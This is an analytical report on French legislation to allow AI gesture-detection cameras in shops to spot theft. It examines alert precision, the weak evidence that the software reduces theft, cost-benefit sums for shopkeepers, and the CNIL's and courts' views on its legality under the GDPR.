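Both sides cited the Olympic experiment when the law committee debated the shop-camera bill. Élisabeth de Maistre, a conservative deputy, said it had shown the technology could be effective. Hervé Saulignac, a Socialist, called the results negligible, if not mediocre. The evaluation doesn't strongly support either view, because the share of alerts that were correct ranged from 22 to 100 percent depending on the event and the operator.

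Those percentages cannot be used as estimates for shops. Precision depends on how often the event occurs, and the rate at which people stray into closed areas of a railway differs from the rate at which customers steal. The software also came from other companies and did not analyse gestures. It did not keep learning after installation, whereas Veesion uses feedback from shop staff. The amendment by Chatelain and colleagues cites a case in which the software mistook a pavement for a person on the ground. That was an error in fall detection, one of the weakest of the eight functions, and it is poor evidence about theft detection.

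Philippe Latombe, a centrist deputy, argued in committee that shop software has the harder task. The Olympic systems looked for crowds and density, he said, while shops want to monitor individuals and "micro-gestures", which multiplies the risk of false positives. The results for weapon detection give his argument some support. Of the eight functions, it was the most similar to spotting an object in someone's hand or against their body. At the film festival, the software raised alarms over people scratching their noses and missed some police weapons carried close to the body. A shop camera usually has a closer view than a street camera, but it may have to detect objects smaller than a rifle, such as a cheese.

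Detecting theft is also more like detecting an abandoned suitcase than detecting someone entering a closed area. The image may show the gesture clearly, but whether it is theft depends on facts the image doesn't show, such as who owns the object and what the customer intends to do next.

Other findings are more favourable to shops. The Olympic software worked better in enclosed spaces than in the open, where rain and changing light interfered with detection. It also became more useful over time as staff learned to set it up properly. Many of the Olympic deployments lasted only a few days, whereas a supermarket keeps the same cameras for years. The many police in the stadiums would have noticed most incidents without the software, but in a small shop with one person at the till, a correct alert may be the only warning.

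The selection of the Olympic suppliers also shows that independent testing is feasible. Before the interior ministry chose them, the national metrology laboratory, LNE, tested five competing products on the same specially made footage. Performance on site still differed from that in the laboratory, so a fair test of theft software would need to cover both settings.

### What a person can see in ten seconds

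Defenders of the software respond to the problem of false alerts by saying that the person who receives an alert decides what to do about it. Veesion described its product to the CNIL as a decision aid. Under the version of the bill published by the Assemblée nationale, an alert cannot by itself justify a decision about an individual, and the people using the software must stay in control of it.

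A guard can rule out many false alerts with a quick look. In the worked example, a guard who recognises three-quarters of the 20 false alerts as harmless, and dismisses none of the true ones, is left with 8 true alerts and 5 false ones. This raises the share of alerts that are correct from 29 to 62 percent, as would cutting the software's false-positive rate to 0.5 percent. Phones, scarves and handkerchiefs are easy to rule out because they usually look nothing like groceries.

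The clip helps less when the software has identified the gesture correctly. Ten seconds of video can show a customer putting a cheese in her coat, but not whether she forgot to take a basket, will put the cheese back in the next aisle or will pay for it. She has not stolen it until she passes the till without paying. A customer who puts her own half-finished bottle of water back into her bag may look just as suspicious, unless the clip starts early enough to show her taking it out.

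This also makes precision hard to measure. Staff can tell right away whether a clip looks suspicious, but they don't learn whether it showed a theft until the customer reaches the till, and by then they may have changed the outcome. Suppose a guard offers the customer a basket, and she puts the cheese in it and pays. Either the alert was false or the guard prevented a theft, and nobody can tell which. A shop that counts every such case as a success will report much higher precision than one that counts only customers who walk out without paying.

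How carefully people check the alerts also matters. In the Olympic experiment, staff saw the type of event but no mark on the picture to show what had triggered the alert. The RATP would have liked such a mark, but the SNCF preferred not to have one, so that staff would analyse the picture themselves instead of relying on the software. A shop worker who opens a clip labelled "suspicious gesture" already has a strong hint about what to see.

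Midy argues for the software on the grounds that shopkeepers are too busy to watch a screen, but they still have to find a few seconds to check each alert. Chatelain told the committee that cheap products would waste shopkeepers' time with incessant false alerts. The burden is small if alerts are as rare as Veesion's total suggests, but staff will leave many unopened if they come as often as they did in Cannes.

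### Stopping the wrong person

Most false alerts probably end without a confrontation, since shopkeepers, according to Midy, do not want trouble in their shops. Paul Molac, a centrist who opposed the bill, told the committee that shopkeepers usually just take the goods back. An honest customer would then usually encounter a guard hovering nearby or a cashier asking about a bag, which some would never notice and others would find humiliating.

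Jean-François Coulomme, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, argued that the software would expose shopkeepers to more danger by making them responsible for stopping suspects. The risk is greatest when staff act before a customer reaches the till, because she can still truthfully say that she was going to pay.

Veesion's 85 percent figure counts alerts, so it doesn't show how many honest customers staff have stopped. Such stops are also hard to trace to the software, because a guard who says "I saw you put something in your coat" need not mention that a phone notification told him where to look. In the Olympic experiment, after an alert led an SNCF operator to spot someone in a closed railway tunnel, the official report named the operator but left out the software, on the reasoning that a human had established the offence. If a shop recorded a mistaken stop in the same way, neither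 the customer nor a court would learn from the record that an alert had prompted it.

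## Does the software reduce theft, and does it pay?

A shopkeeper may accept false alerts if the software prevents enough theft. It is hard to say whether it does, partly because nobody knows how much shoplifting there is in France. Politicians and companies cite figures from police records, victim surveys and retail trade estimates, which measure different things.

### Three ways of counting theft

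Three deputies cited a police figure of about 42,000 shoplifting offences a year in the law committee's debate of 28 January 2026, which Midy reproduces in his report on the bill. Katiana Levavasseur and Agnès Firmin Le Bodo said the figure was for 2022, and Firmin Le Bodo added that it was 14 percent higher than the year before. Brigitte Liso gave the same figure for 2024.

More recent Interior Ministry figures suggest that it belongs to 2022. RTL's *Des fois, ils ne nous laissent que le carton* (2026) reported that shoplifting complaints rose by 9 percent between 2024 and 2025 and kept rising in the first half of 2026, when there were 33,000. If the increase was again 9 percent, there were about 30,000 complaints in the first half of 2025, which implies roughly 60,000 for that year and 55,000 for 2024. Growth of 14 percent a year from 42,000 in 2022 also gives 55,000 in 2024. This assumes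 that complaints are spread evenly over the year and that RTL and the deputies were counting the same offences.

Even 60,000 complaints a year would be only one for every five French shops. Midy and Molac, who disagreed about the bill, both told the committee that shopkeepers seldom go to the police. De Maistre said that only a tenth of complaints end in a conviction, which discourages shopkeepers from making them. The Interior Ministry's statistics department, SSMSI (2024), warns that many victims do not file a complaint, so recorded offences understate the total. A rise in complaints can mean more theft or more reporting. The software may itself encourage reporting, because it gives shops a video clip to show the police.

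The national theft total can't show whether the software works either. At most 1 percent of French shops use it, so halving theft in all of those shops would lower the total by about half a percent, unless they have far more theft than average.

Victim surveys include unreported crimes because they question people directly. Vie publique's *Enquête sur le vécu et le ressenti en matière de sécurité* describes the official annual survey, whose 2025 edition found that the number of victims of most offences had more or less stabilised in 2024. That survey covers crimes against individuals, not thefts from shops. Deputies relied instead on a survey in which 82 percent of shopkeepers said they had been victims of theft in 2024. Levavasseur, apparently referring to the same survey, attributed it to an association and said that it counted anyone who had suffered at least one theft, which means that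 a shop that lost one chocolate bar would count the same as one that lost €60,000 of stock.

The estimates in euros come from the trade. In its submission to the CNIL of 10 March 2022, Veesion wrote that shoplifting cost France €5 billion a year, and gave no source. A day later PERIFEM put the annual loss at about €7 billion, citing in a footnote a 2017 figure from the study *Retail Security in Europe*. In January 2026, De Maistre still presented "nearly 7 billion euros" as a current figure.

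If the average theft were €20, €7 billion would mean 350 million thefts a year, or about five for every person in France. Either the average theft is much larger than €20 or the total includes other losses. Trade surveys often measure shrinkage, the difference between the stock a shop should have and the stock it can find. Shrinkage also includes theft by employees, damaged goods and counting mistakes.

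### Four percent of sales and a 2 percent margin

Supporters of Midy's bill said that theft can take up to 4 percent of a shop's sales, while the average net margin is 2 percent. Both figures appear in the explanatory statement of a twin bill that Senator Antoine Lefèvre tabled in November 2025. He cited no source for either, and neither did the deputies who repeated them in committee.

The comparison is between a maximum and an average. If €7 billion were 4 percent of sales, French shops would sell €175 billion a year. They sell far more than that, so if the trade's estimate is roughly right, 4 percent is the loss at badly hit shops, not typical ones. De Maistre nevertheless told the committee that a 4 percent loss was twice the shops' margin and that the survival of many was at stake.

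A net margin is also what remains after all costs, including stolen goods, so a shop with a 2 percent margin and theft equal to 4 percent of sales is still making a profit. If it could cut theft by a quarter at little cost, its profit would rise from 2 to about 3 percent of sales, an increase of about half.

Coulomme told the committee that he had asked shopkeepers about closures in his area, and that they blamed parking charges, franchise fees, rents and online competition. None, he said, had mentioned theft. Yoann Gillet, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement national who had managed shops, said that theft often bankrupts small ones, but neither man gave figures.

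### The savings that shopkeepers and suppliers report

Judson, the supermarket operator whom Farrant interviewed, recalled losing nearly €60,000 in his first year without the software. Cutting that loss by roughly half would save him about €30,000 a year. Gharbi, the Paris pharmacist, estimated that she saved €4,000 a year and said she also avoided paying for a security guard. Her estimate is plausible, since she would need to prevent only about four €20 thefts a week. Lefèvre gives the example of a shop with losses at that rate, which come to €4,160 a year.

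Midy gave the committee a general figure of a 20 to 50 percent reduction in theft. At one point he said that the 2,000 to 3,000 shopkeepers using the software had observed this reduction. Chatelain asked how the panel of shops had been chosen. Midy replied that the figures came from the committee's hearings, which allowed him to give only a range, and that he would try to get more detail about the method. She then asked whether Veesion had put the panel together, since its website publishes customer case studies. Midy cited PERIFEM, several companies the committee had heard from, and "available scientific data", but did not name a study.

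The range therefore comes at least partly from businesses that would benefit from the bill. PERIFEM represents retailers, who have reason to want software that works, but according to its submission to the CNIL, it also represents French start-ups that design smart cameras. De Maistre told the committee that the reduction was 30 to 50 percent, and later that theft had fallen by 30 percent in equipped areas in Germany and the Netherlands, but she cited no study for either claim.

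Midy also said that there was much better data from countries where the technology had been legal for years. He said he had left it out because those countries often allow facial recognition or other biometrics, which would make the reduction in theft larger than the French bill could achieve. He argued instead that shopkeepers in Britain and the United States do not pay for subscriptions every month just to please the suppliers. Their payments are reasonable evidence that many shopkeepers think the software is worth the money, but they may be wrong, because they cannot see most of the theft in their shops with or without it.

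### The CNIL's doubts and the industry's reply

In a passage quoted by Chatelain and colleagues, the CNIL found the evidence for Veesion's benefits too weak, but it did not conclude that the software fails to reduce theft.

The regulator also had doubts about video surveillance in general. In a draft position circulated in 2022, it wrote that video surveillance had kept spreading for decades despite the lack of reliable studies of its effectiveness. Veesion quoted this sentence in its reply and objected to other words in it, but did not supply a study. It wrote that automatic analysis makes shop cameras more effective without changing their principles.

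Both Veesion and PERIFEM relied on an OpinionWay poll, which PERIFEM and the polling company had published that month. It found that 84 percent of French people favoured video surveillance in large food shops, and that more than 80 percent would accept smart cameras in shops to protect people and goods. The poll shows that shoppers like the idea of safer shops, but it provides no evidence on whether the cameras prevent theft.

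In 2026, the two sides still disagreed about what the experts thought. Saulignac told the committee that, according to the CNIL's written answers, the technology worked "a little" for people's safety and much less well for theft. Midy said experts considered AI much more clearly useful against shoplifting than against armed robbery.

### Why a fall in losses is weak evidence

Judson's losses may well have halved, but the software may have had little to do with it. An owner who has just lost €60,000 usually makes several changes at once. He might also move the spirits closer to the till, hire a guard, ban a few regular thieves or count the stock more carefully. If he does all this in the month he installs the software, he cannot tell from his accounts which change caused the drop.

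The choice of starting year also matters. Judson compared later losses with those of his first year, when a new operator is still learning where goods disappear and who takes them. Even in an established shop, owners tend to buy security after a bad year. Suppose a shop loses €45,000 a year on average, but between €30,000 and €60,000 in any given year, depending on luck. If the owner installs the software after a €60,000 year and losses return to their average, they will have fallen by 25 percent, which is within Midy's range, even if the software prevented no thefts.

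Suppliers also choose which results to publish. If 100 shops bought software that had no effect, losses would still fall in about half of them the following year, because losses vary by chance. Once the disappointed owners cancelled and the rest renewed, the supplier would have about fifty customers who sincerely believed the software worked, and could introduce them to journalists and deputies.

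The software may reduce theft in one shop but increase it in another. The bill would require shops to tell customers about the software before they enter. Saulignac argued that this notice would send thieves to shops without the software, including small ones that cannot afford it. If he is right, the software would save the first shop money without reducing theft in France as a whole.

Some errors make the software look less effective than it is. If shoplifting is rising by 9 percent a year, a shop whose losses stay level is doing better than its neighbours, but a simple before-and-after comparison would show no benefit. Staff who receive alerts will also notice thefts they used to miss, so the number of known thefts could rise while the real number falls. Stock counts are therefore a better measure than recorded incidents.

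### A trial that could measure the effect

A fair test would compare shops that use the software with similar shops that do not, over the same period. Researchers could recruit shops that want the software and draw lots to decide which half gets it immediately and which half waits a year. With random assignment, unusual losses in the starting year, extra guards and rising prices should affect both groups about equally. The shops would count frequently stolen goods, such as spirits, meat and cosmetics, every month, and people who did not know which group a shop was in would check the counts. Researchers would then compare the two groups' missing stock as a share of sales, including any shops that gave up on the software halfway through.

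The number of shops depends on how much their losses vary and how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A common rule of thumb, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, is

shops per group ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the shops' losses, as a percentage of the average, and d is the reduction to be detected. If s is 40 percent, detecting a 20 percent reduction takes 64 shops in each group, and detecting a 10 percent reduction takes 256. The 40 percent is an assumption, but the sums suggest that a trial would need hundreds of shops at most, and thousands in France already use the software.

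To measure whether the software moves theft to other shops, the researchers could randomly assign it by town instead of by shop, and count stock in neighbouring shops that never get it. This would take more shops, because shops in the same town resemble one another.

A third group of shops could run the software with the notice at the door but send no alerts to staff. If losses fell as much there as in shops with alerts, the fall would be due to the notice rather than the alerts. Jordan Guitton, another Rassemblement national deputy, told the committee that cameras deter people from stealing but that no report could measure this precisely. Including the third group would come close to providing that measurement.

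The shop-camera bill offered a chance to collect such evidence. In his report, Midy presents the experiment as a way to assess what the technology adds for shopkeepers, although he told the committee that its effectiveness was already known. Philippe Gosselin, a conservative deputy, suggested limiting the experiment to certain départements because he was worried about its scope. The limit would also have left the other départements as a comparison group. Midy said Gosselin's suggestion raised a good question and left it to a later decree.

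### The pharmacist's sum

Gharbi pays €200 a month for the software, or €2,400 a year. If her €4,000 is the value of the thefts it prevents, she is €1,600 better off after paying the subscription. If she had already deducted the subscription, the software prevents €6,400 of theft. Farrant does not specify which Gharbi meant.

Doing without a guard saves her money only if she would otherwise have hired one. A full-time guard on the French minimum wage costs about €1,800 a month before employer contributions, or €21,600 a year. Paying that to prevent €4,000 of theft would make little sense, though she might also want a guard for safety.

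Her €4,000 may also be the shelf price of the goods. If she paid 70 percent of that for them, preventing the thefts saves her only €2,800, which leaves €400 after the subscription. The shelf price is the right measure only if she would have sold the stolen item and could not replace it in time.

For any shop, the software pays if

L × r > C

where L is the annual loss from theft, r is the share of it that the software prevents and C is the annual cost. The cost includes the time that staff spend on alerts. Ten alerts a day at one minute each, over 300 days, take 50 hours. If an hour of work costs the shop €20, that adds €1,000 a year.

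| Annual loss from theft | Reduction needed to cover €2,400 | Reduction needed with 50 hours of staff time (€3,400) |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 | 80% | Cannot break even |
| €5,000 | 48% | 68% |
| €12,000 | 20% | 28% |
| €60,000 | 4% | 6% |

If Judson pays about what Gharbi does, the software would be worth buying even if it had only a tenth of the effect he reports. A large shop can cover the price even if the effect is well below the claimed 20 to 50 percent, which may explain why so many owners renew without asking for a study. A small shop with little theft needs an effect in that range, and possibly a larger one, to cover the price.

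Responding to alerts takes staff time, which can turn a gain into a loss. Gharbi's €1,600 would pay for 80 hours of staff time a year, or 16 minutes a day. One alert a day would take very little of that. Latombe told the committee that earlier trials of connected shops in Paris, which were meant to prevent theft and make shopping easier, had ended because guards constantly had to step in over false positives. In such cases, the extra staff can cost far more than the software.

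### What a small shop can afford

The committee members also disagreed about the price. Midy said existing products cost about €20 a month, a tenth of what Gharbi pays. Latombe said they cost a fortune and only supermarkets and shopping centres could afford them. Molac thought the cost would put a small rural shop out of business.

Freby's supermarket in Bordeaux pays even more than Gharbi, and Midy did not name a product that costs €20 a month. He may have meant a much simpler one. At €240 a year, a shop that loses €3,000 to theft would cover the cost by reducing theft by only 8 percent, so the price difference matters a great deal to small shops. The low price also applies only if the shop already has suitable cameras, as Midy said most do.

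A village shop with sales of €300,000 and the 2 percent margin that the bill's supporters cite makes €6,000 a year. A subscription of €200 a month would take €2,400 of that. If theft costs the shop 4 percent of sales, or €12,000, it could break even with a 20 percent reduction in theft, the bottom of Midy's range, provided that staff spend almost no time on alerts. If theft costs it 1 percent, or €3,000, the software would have to reduce theft by 80 percent to cover the subscription, so Molac's worry is justified in that case.

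### Mirrors, tags, guards and ordinary cameras

Opponents of the bill argued that shops had cheaper and less intrusive options. The amendment by Chatelain and colleagues would have required proof that a shop had tried other measures and found them insufficient before it could use the software. The amendment listed guards, mirrors and better-organised shelves as proven measures but cited no study. Martin gave figures for some of these measures in committee.

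| Measure | Claimed effect | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture alerts | 20 to 50% less theft | Midy, citing suppliers, PERIFEM and unnamed scientific data |
| Mirrors | 38% less theft | Martin, citing shops in Lyon |
| Fewer blind spots | 22% less theft in three months | Martin, citing an experiment in Toulouse |
| Securing "hot spots" in the shop | 55% lower losses | Martin, citing a study by the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir |
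| Electronic tags | No figure | Latombe said that they work |
| Guards | No figure | Chatelain and colleagues call them proven |

These numbers do not show that mirrors work better than software. Martin did not give the number of shops, a comparison group or, except for Toulouse, the period measured. The results of a shop that installs mirrors after a bad year are hard to interpret for the same reasons as Judson's. Three months is also short enough that a seasonal change could look like an effect of the mirrors. Midy accepted the 38 percent figure without asking where it came from. He replied that a mirror helps only while the shopkeeper is looking at it, and called the software "mirror 2.0".

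Unlike camera software, tags don't require the shop to interpret anybody's movements, because a gate at the exit detects a tag that the cashier hasn't removed or deactivated. Latombe pointed out that Veesion's software will never go into fitting rooms, which are the main problem in some shops. A tag still works if somebody hides a garment under their clothes there and walks out with it. Tagging takes labour, though, and is easier to justify for a coat or a bottle of whisky than for a camembert.

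Guards cost the most, at €21,600 or more a year each. A guard who halved theft would pay for himself only in a shop that was losing at least €43,000 a year to theft. But a guard can stop a thief, calm an argument and reassure staff, none of which the software does. A shop can also use both and have the guard respond to the alerts.

Citing studies she did not name, Chatelain told the committee that cameras help to solve past offences or push offenders out of view, and that they deter equally well whether or not they are switched on. If she is right, a shop with ordinary cameras may already get most of the deterrence, and the software would have to pay for itself through the thefts that staff interrupt after an alert.

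The order in which a shop buys these measures also affects whether they pay for themselves. If the village shop with €12,000 of annual theft puts up mirrors first, and they really do cut theft by 38 percent, its losses fall to €7,440 a year. Software that prevents 20 percent of the remaining theft saves €1,488, which no longer covers a €2,400 subscription.

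## Is it legal to use in a French shop today?

French law clearly allows shops to film their customers, but the CNIL holds that analysing their gestures automatically requires a specific law, and none existed as of September 2026. Veesion and PERIFEM dispute parts of this reasoning. The main court ruling in the CNIL's favour concerns city streets, so it supports the CNIL's position on shops but does not settle whether they may legally use the software.

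### What the prefect's permission covers

Prefects grant permission for shop cameras under Article L. 251-2 of the Internal Security Code, after consulting a local commission on video surveillance. Permission lasts five years and is renewable. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Midy, 2026) traces this system to a law of January 1995, which the Constitutional Council accepted on condition that safeguards protected individual freedoms. A shop that also wants to film the area just outside its door must inform the mayor and get permission for that too.

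A supermarket with the prefect's permission must still follow data protection law, because Article L. 251-1 of the code makes its cameras subject to the GDPR. It can therefore hold a valid permit for every camera and still break the law by how it uses the images.

The code does not mention software that analyses images. Sophie Ricourt Vaginay, a deputy from the right-wing UDR, told the law committee that the legal framework already existed, because a shop is a private space where the law has allowed cameras for years. If she is right, the software is a better way to watch a screen the shopkeeper is already allowed to watch, and the shop needs no further permission.

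### Why the CNIL treats analysis as a separate step

The CNIL took the opposite view in its July 2022 position. A person watching a screen notices only a small part of what the cameras film, whereas software extracts information from every frame, including about customers nobody would have looked at. *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, an English summary of the position, reports the regulator's concern that automation could lead to massive processing of personal data and make intrusive technology seem normal.

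The CNIL called for a case-by-case assessment of such software rather than concluding that all of it is illegal, because the risk depends on where the cameras are, whom they film and what the operator wants to find out. It was stricter about cameras governed by the Internal Security Code, which include shop cameras. According to Midy's account of the CNIL's position, nobody may add analysis software to these cameras without a specific legal text that strictly limits its use.

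In 2022 it was still somewhat unclear whether the position applied to shops. It covered "public spaces" but not places closed to the public, and a shop is private property that anyone may enter. The CNIL's legal summary of November 2024 covers the street and "certain places open to the public", but does not list those places.

In October 2025, Nacera Bekhat, head of the digital economy and financial sector at the French regulator CNIL, said that systems which analyse behaviour across all or almost all of a shop to detect theft "cannot be deployed as they currently stand" and would need a law with strong safeguards. She was answering a question about Veesion and similar suppliers (Baqué, 2025, *Walking through a store aisle does not mean I have consented*).

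A CNIL position is the regulator's interpretation of the law, and a court can overrule it. But the CNIL can inspect a shop and fine it, and the shop would then have to go to court to show that the regulator was wrong.

### Legal basis, necessity and proportionality

Under the GDPR, a shop needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. One is consent, but Bekhat does not think customers consent by walking down an aisle, and customers who do not know about the software cannot agree to it. The realistic basis for a private shop is its legitimate interest in preventing theft. This basis holds only if customers' rights and interests do not outweigh the shop's.

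The IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*, written for privacy professionals, concluded that the CNIL's January 2022 draft would have ruled out legitimate interest as a legal basis most of the time, especially where people do not reasonably expect the analysis. The draft excluded it outright for cameras that sort people by age, gender or emotion to show them advertising. The 2024 legal summary, by contrast, neither excludes nor favours any legal basis and leaves the choice to each case, so a shop can at least argue that preventing theft is a legitimate interest.

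The shop must also show that the analysis is necessary before it installs the software. The considerations listed in the CNIL's summary are whether less intrusive means exist and how useful the system is in practice. The weak evidence on whether the software reduces theft is therefore a legal problem as well as a commercial one. A fall in losses after a bad year does not show that mirrors or security tags would have been insufficient.

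Proportionality requires weighing the software's benefit against its effect on everyone the cameras film. In a shop with ten thefts per 1,000 visits, the software analyses all 1,000 visits to find the ten thefts. The CNIL essentially made a judgement about proportionality when it found that the evidence of Veesion's benefit was not convincing enough to justify the many false alerts.

In 2025 the CNIL applied both tests to cameras some tobacconists were using to check customers' ages. According to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), the cameras appeared neither necessary nor proportionate. Tobacconists still have to ask customers for proof that they are adults.

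Age cameras are an imperfect comparison for theft software. A tobacconist can check a customer's age in seconds by asking for an identity card, but a supermarket has no equally easy way to find out what is under a coat. Necessity is therefore easier to argue for theft software. Proportionality may be harder to argue, because the software analyses customers' movements throughout the visit, while the age camera analyses a customer's face at the counter.

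### Why customers cannot really object

Article 21 of the GDPR gives people the right to object when an organisation uses their data on the basis of legitimate interest. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. In its 2024 summary, the CNIL stresses that people must be able to object at any time and that their objection must have a real effect.

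If a customer emails her supermarket to object to the software, the cameras will still film her on her next visit. To leave her out of the analysis, the software would have to recognise her, probably by her face. Veesion says it avoids this kind of identification.

The shop could try something simpler, such as a badge for customers who object or a few aisles without analysis. But a thief could wear the badge or carry the goods to those aisles. The CNIL says more generally that most augmented cameras cannot exclude people who object from analysis, and that in some cases a right to object would defeat the purpose of the system. Bekhat said the same of theft detection.

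A shop could argue that it may refuse a customer's objection because preventing theft is a compelling ground. This is probably its best argument under Article 21, but it is hard to apply to every customer at once. The shop would have to show why its interest in analysing that customer outweighs the objection, and it usually has no reason to suspect them. It would also need a way to receive and consider objections, which a camera alone does not provide.

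Midy accepted that a right to object would be impractical. He proposed telling customers about the software before they enter, so that anyone who disagrees can shop elsewhere. He told the committee that people can always choose not to go into a shop, whereas they cannot avoid the street.

That works better for a customer with five supermarkets nearby than for one with a single pharmacy. It also changes the right itself, because someone who objects under the GDPR should be able to stop the analysis and still buy her groceries. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025) makes a similar point about the tobacconists' cameras, which effectively force people to submit to facial analysis to buy age-restricted goods.

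### Who can take the right away

A shop cannot cancel the right to object by putting up a sign. Article 23 of the GDPR allows EU or national law to restrict the right through a "legislative measure", for purposes that include preventing and detecting crime. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and must respect the essence of fundamental rights.

In its 2024 summary, the CNIL says a "legislative measure" must be at least a regulatory text, such as a decree, so an act of Parliament is not always needed. The text must explain why the right must be removed and what protects people instead. Public bodies such as town councils can sometimes adopt such a text within their legal powers. A supermarket cannot make regulations, so it depends on the state to adopt one.

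The second reason for requiring a law is Article 34 of the Constitution, which reserves for Parliament the rules on the fundamental guarantees of civil liberties. The CNIL applies this to the most intrusive cameras, particularly those that public authorities use to detect and prosecute offences. The argument fits a city's police cameras better than a shop's, because a guard who asks a customer to pay is not exercising police powers.

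The CNIL has varied on whether a law is required or a decree is enough. In a leaflet for local authorities, it accepted either as authorisation for software that detects offences (CNIL, 2023). Under the 2024 summary, only Parliament can authorise police uses, and Bekhat called for a law for shops. The difference helps shopkeepers little, because a general wish to prevent theft does not count as either a law or a decree.

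French law can exclude the right to object when software only produces statistics, such as how many people pass a display or how long the queues are. The results must be anonymous totals, and the system must not trigger an immediate decision about anyone. A gesture alert does not meet these conditions, because its purpose is to make a guard look at one customer immediately.

| Use of cameras | The CNIL's view | Main reason |
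|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filming in a shop exposed to theft | Lawful with the prefect's permission, if the shop follows the GDPR | The Internal Security Code covers it |
| Counting people for anonymous statistics | Possible without a right to object, under conditions | Special rules for statistics |
| Gesture alerts across a shop | Unlawful without a specific law | Customers cannot effectively object |
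| Checking ages at a tobacconist's | Neither necessary nor proportionate | Tobacconists must ask for proof of age anyway |
| City cameras that detect offences automatically | Unlawful without a specific law | Effect on civil liberties |

The CNIL treats cameras at self-service tills differently from systems that cover the whole shop, and in May 2025 it reminded retailers of the rules for till cameras.

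### Testing Veesion's defence

Veesion argues that its software complies with the GDPR mainly because it does not identify anyone, does not process biometric data and leaves every decision to a human. These arguments are all relevant, but none is a full answer to the CNIL's objection.

The software does not need the customer's name, but a clip that lets a guard find her in the shop is still personal data, so the GDPR applies.

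Élisa Martin's argument that body movements are biometric data is harder to assess. Pose estimation is clearly technical processing of a physical or behavioural trait, but the GDPR's definition also requires that the data allow or confirm a person's identification. Some software can recognise people by the way they walk, so a long enough series of stick figures might allow identification even if nobody uses it that way, though two seconds of an arm moving towards a coat probably would not.

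Even if the data were biometric, Article 9, the GDPR's strictest rule, might not apply. It generally prohibits using biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone. A system used to detect theft without identifying the thief does not have that purpose. The CNIL also defines biometric systems by their aim of identifying or authenticating a person. So if Veesion's software works as the company describes, Veesion has the better argument on Article 9.

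Opponents still argue that the data is biometric. La Quadrature du Net (2024) devoted a section to this argument in a complaint to the CNIL about video analysis in railway stations. The complaint also had separate sections on the lack of a legal basis and the lack of a right to object, and either of these arguments could succeed even if the one about biometrics fails.

The CNIL's 2022 position requires a specific legal text for augmented cameras that do not identify people. It expressly excludes facial recognition and other biometric systems, for which the law has stricter rules. The CNIL's case against Veesion therefore doesn't depend on biometrics. Veesion points out that it performs no facial recognition, but this only exempts it from an additional ban, not from the requirement for a specific legal text.

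The human decision matters mainly for Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Having a guard watch the clip, wait until the customer reaches the till and then decide what to do probably avoids that problem, provided he actually checks. His review can also protect the customer from a false accusation. But the software has already analysed her and everyone around her by the time he opens the clip, so his review doesn't let her refuse the analysis.

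PERIFEM goes further than Veesion and argues that existing law already permits such uses. That would let shops use the software now, whereas the CNIL's position is that they must wait for Parliament. The Conseil d'État has since rejected one version of PERIFEM's argument, but in a case about cars.

### How far the Nice ruling reaches

The city of Nice wanted its parking software to monitor the cameras outside schools during school hours and alert the municipal police in real time. In May 2025 the CNIL issued an opinion that current law did not permit this, and Nice asked the Conseil d'État to annul the opinion.

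The city of Nice argued that Article L. 251-2 of the Internal Security Code, which allows cities to film their streets for certain purposes, also allowed them to analyse the footage automatically. The Conseil d'État rejected this argument in *Commune de Nice* (30 January 2026). It held that software that systematically and automatically analyses images from public spaces is not permitted just because the article doesn't mention it. The court found no other provision that allowed such software, so it concluded that the CNIL had made no legal error.

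The ruling is unfavourable to shops because the same article governs their cameras. Neither the paragraphs on streets nor the paragraph that lets a supermarket film its aisles mentions software, and it would be odd to read that omission as a ban for streets but as permission for shops. The ruling also concerned a relatively modest use, since the software looked for cars in places where they should not be and did not analyse how people moved their arms.

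But there are two good reasons not to apply the ruling to shops automatically. First, the judges wrote about "public spaces" and quoted only the parts of the article that deal with the street. Second, a city is a public authority and needs a legal power for what it does, whereas a business can generally do anything the law does not forbid. A shopkeeper could argue that he doesn't need permission to use the software and only has to comply with the GDPR.

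That argument comes back to the right to object, which the judges did not discuss. There are therefore two independent arguments against using the software in shops. The first rests on a ruling about what the code does not mention, which applies to shops by analogy. The second rests on the GDPR, which applies to them directly. A shop would have to defeat both to show that its use is lawful.

The Conseil d'État also issued an order concerning Veesion on 21 June 2024 (no. 495153). In French administrative courts, an order usually comes from a single judge, often in urgent proceedings that do not decide the main legal question. An order alone therefore does not show that the court found the software illegal. The Nice ruling carries more weight on the meaning of the code, because two chambers of the court sat together to decide that question.

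### "Grey area" and the duty to tell customers

Euronews (2026) reported that the regulator, the CNIL, considers commercial use prohibited without a specific law. The same article reported that the technology "sits in a legal grey area", which is a reasonable description of some doubt the Nice ruling left about shops, but not of the CNIL's position.

Politicians have used similarly soft language. Midy first told the committee that the shops' use of the software was "not totally authorised", and Cyrielle Chatelain replied that this meant it was prohibited. Hervé Saulignac, who spoke before Chatelain, called the situation a legal vacuum, and Midy later agreed with him. But a vacuum would help shops only if the absence of a rule meant permission, and the CNIL holds that it does not for cameras under the Internal Security Code. In short, the regulator considers the use unlawful, and shops have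 an untested counter-argument based on their private status.

Article 13 of the GDPR requires organisations to tell people how they use their data, although no French law written specifically for theft detection requires a notice. Euronews's report that France does not require shops to inform customers when they use the software is therefore wrong as a general statement. The CNIL's 2024 summary adds that people must know, in particular, that the cameras are augmented. The operator should explain what the system does, because people cannot see the analysis happening.

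The shop needs to tell customers that software analyses their movements for signs of theft, who is responsible, how long it keeps the clips and what rights they have, so an ordinary sign with a picture of a camera is not enough. The sign would also have to mention the right to object, even though the shop cannot let customers use it.

A better sign would let customers complain or go elsewhere, but it would not make the software lawful. Shops have a practical reason to avoid detailed signs, which may worry customers and draw a regulator's attention. However, some shops may expect a visible warning to deter thieves.

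### Why shops keep using it

A CNIL position does not by itself stop shops from using the software. To stop a particular shop, the CNIL has to learn about the system, establish how the shop uses it and take action against whoever is responsible. The shop is normally responsible because it decides to analyse its customers, but Veesion also has duties as the supplier that handles the clips.

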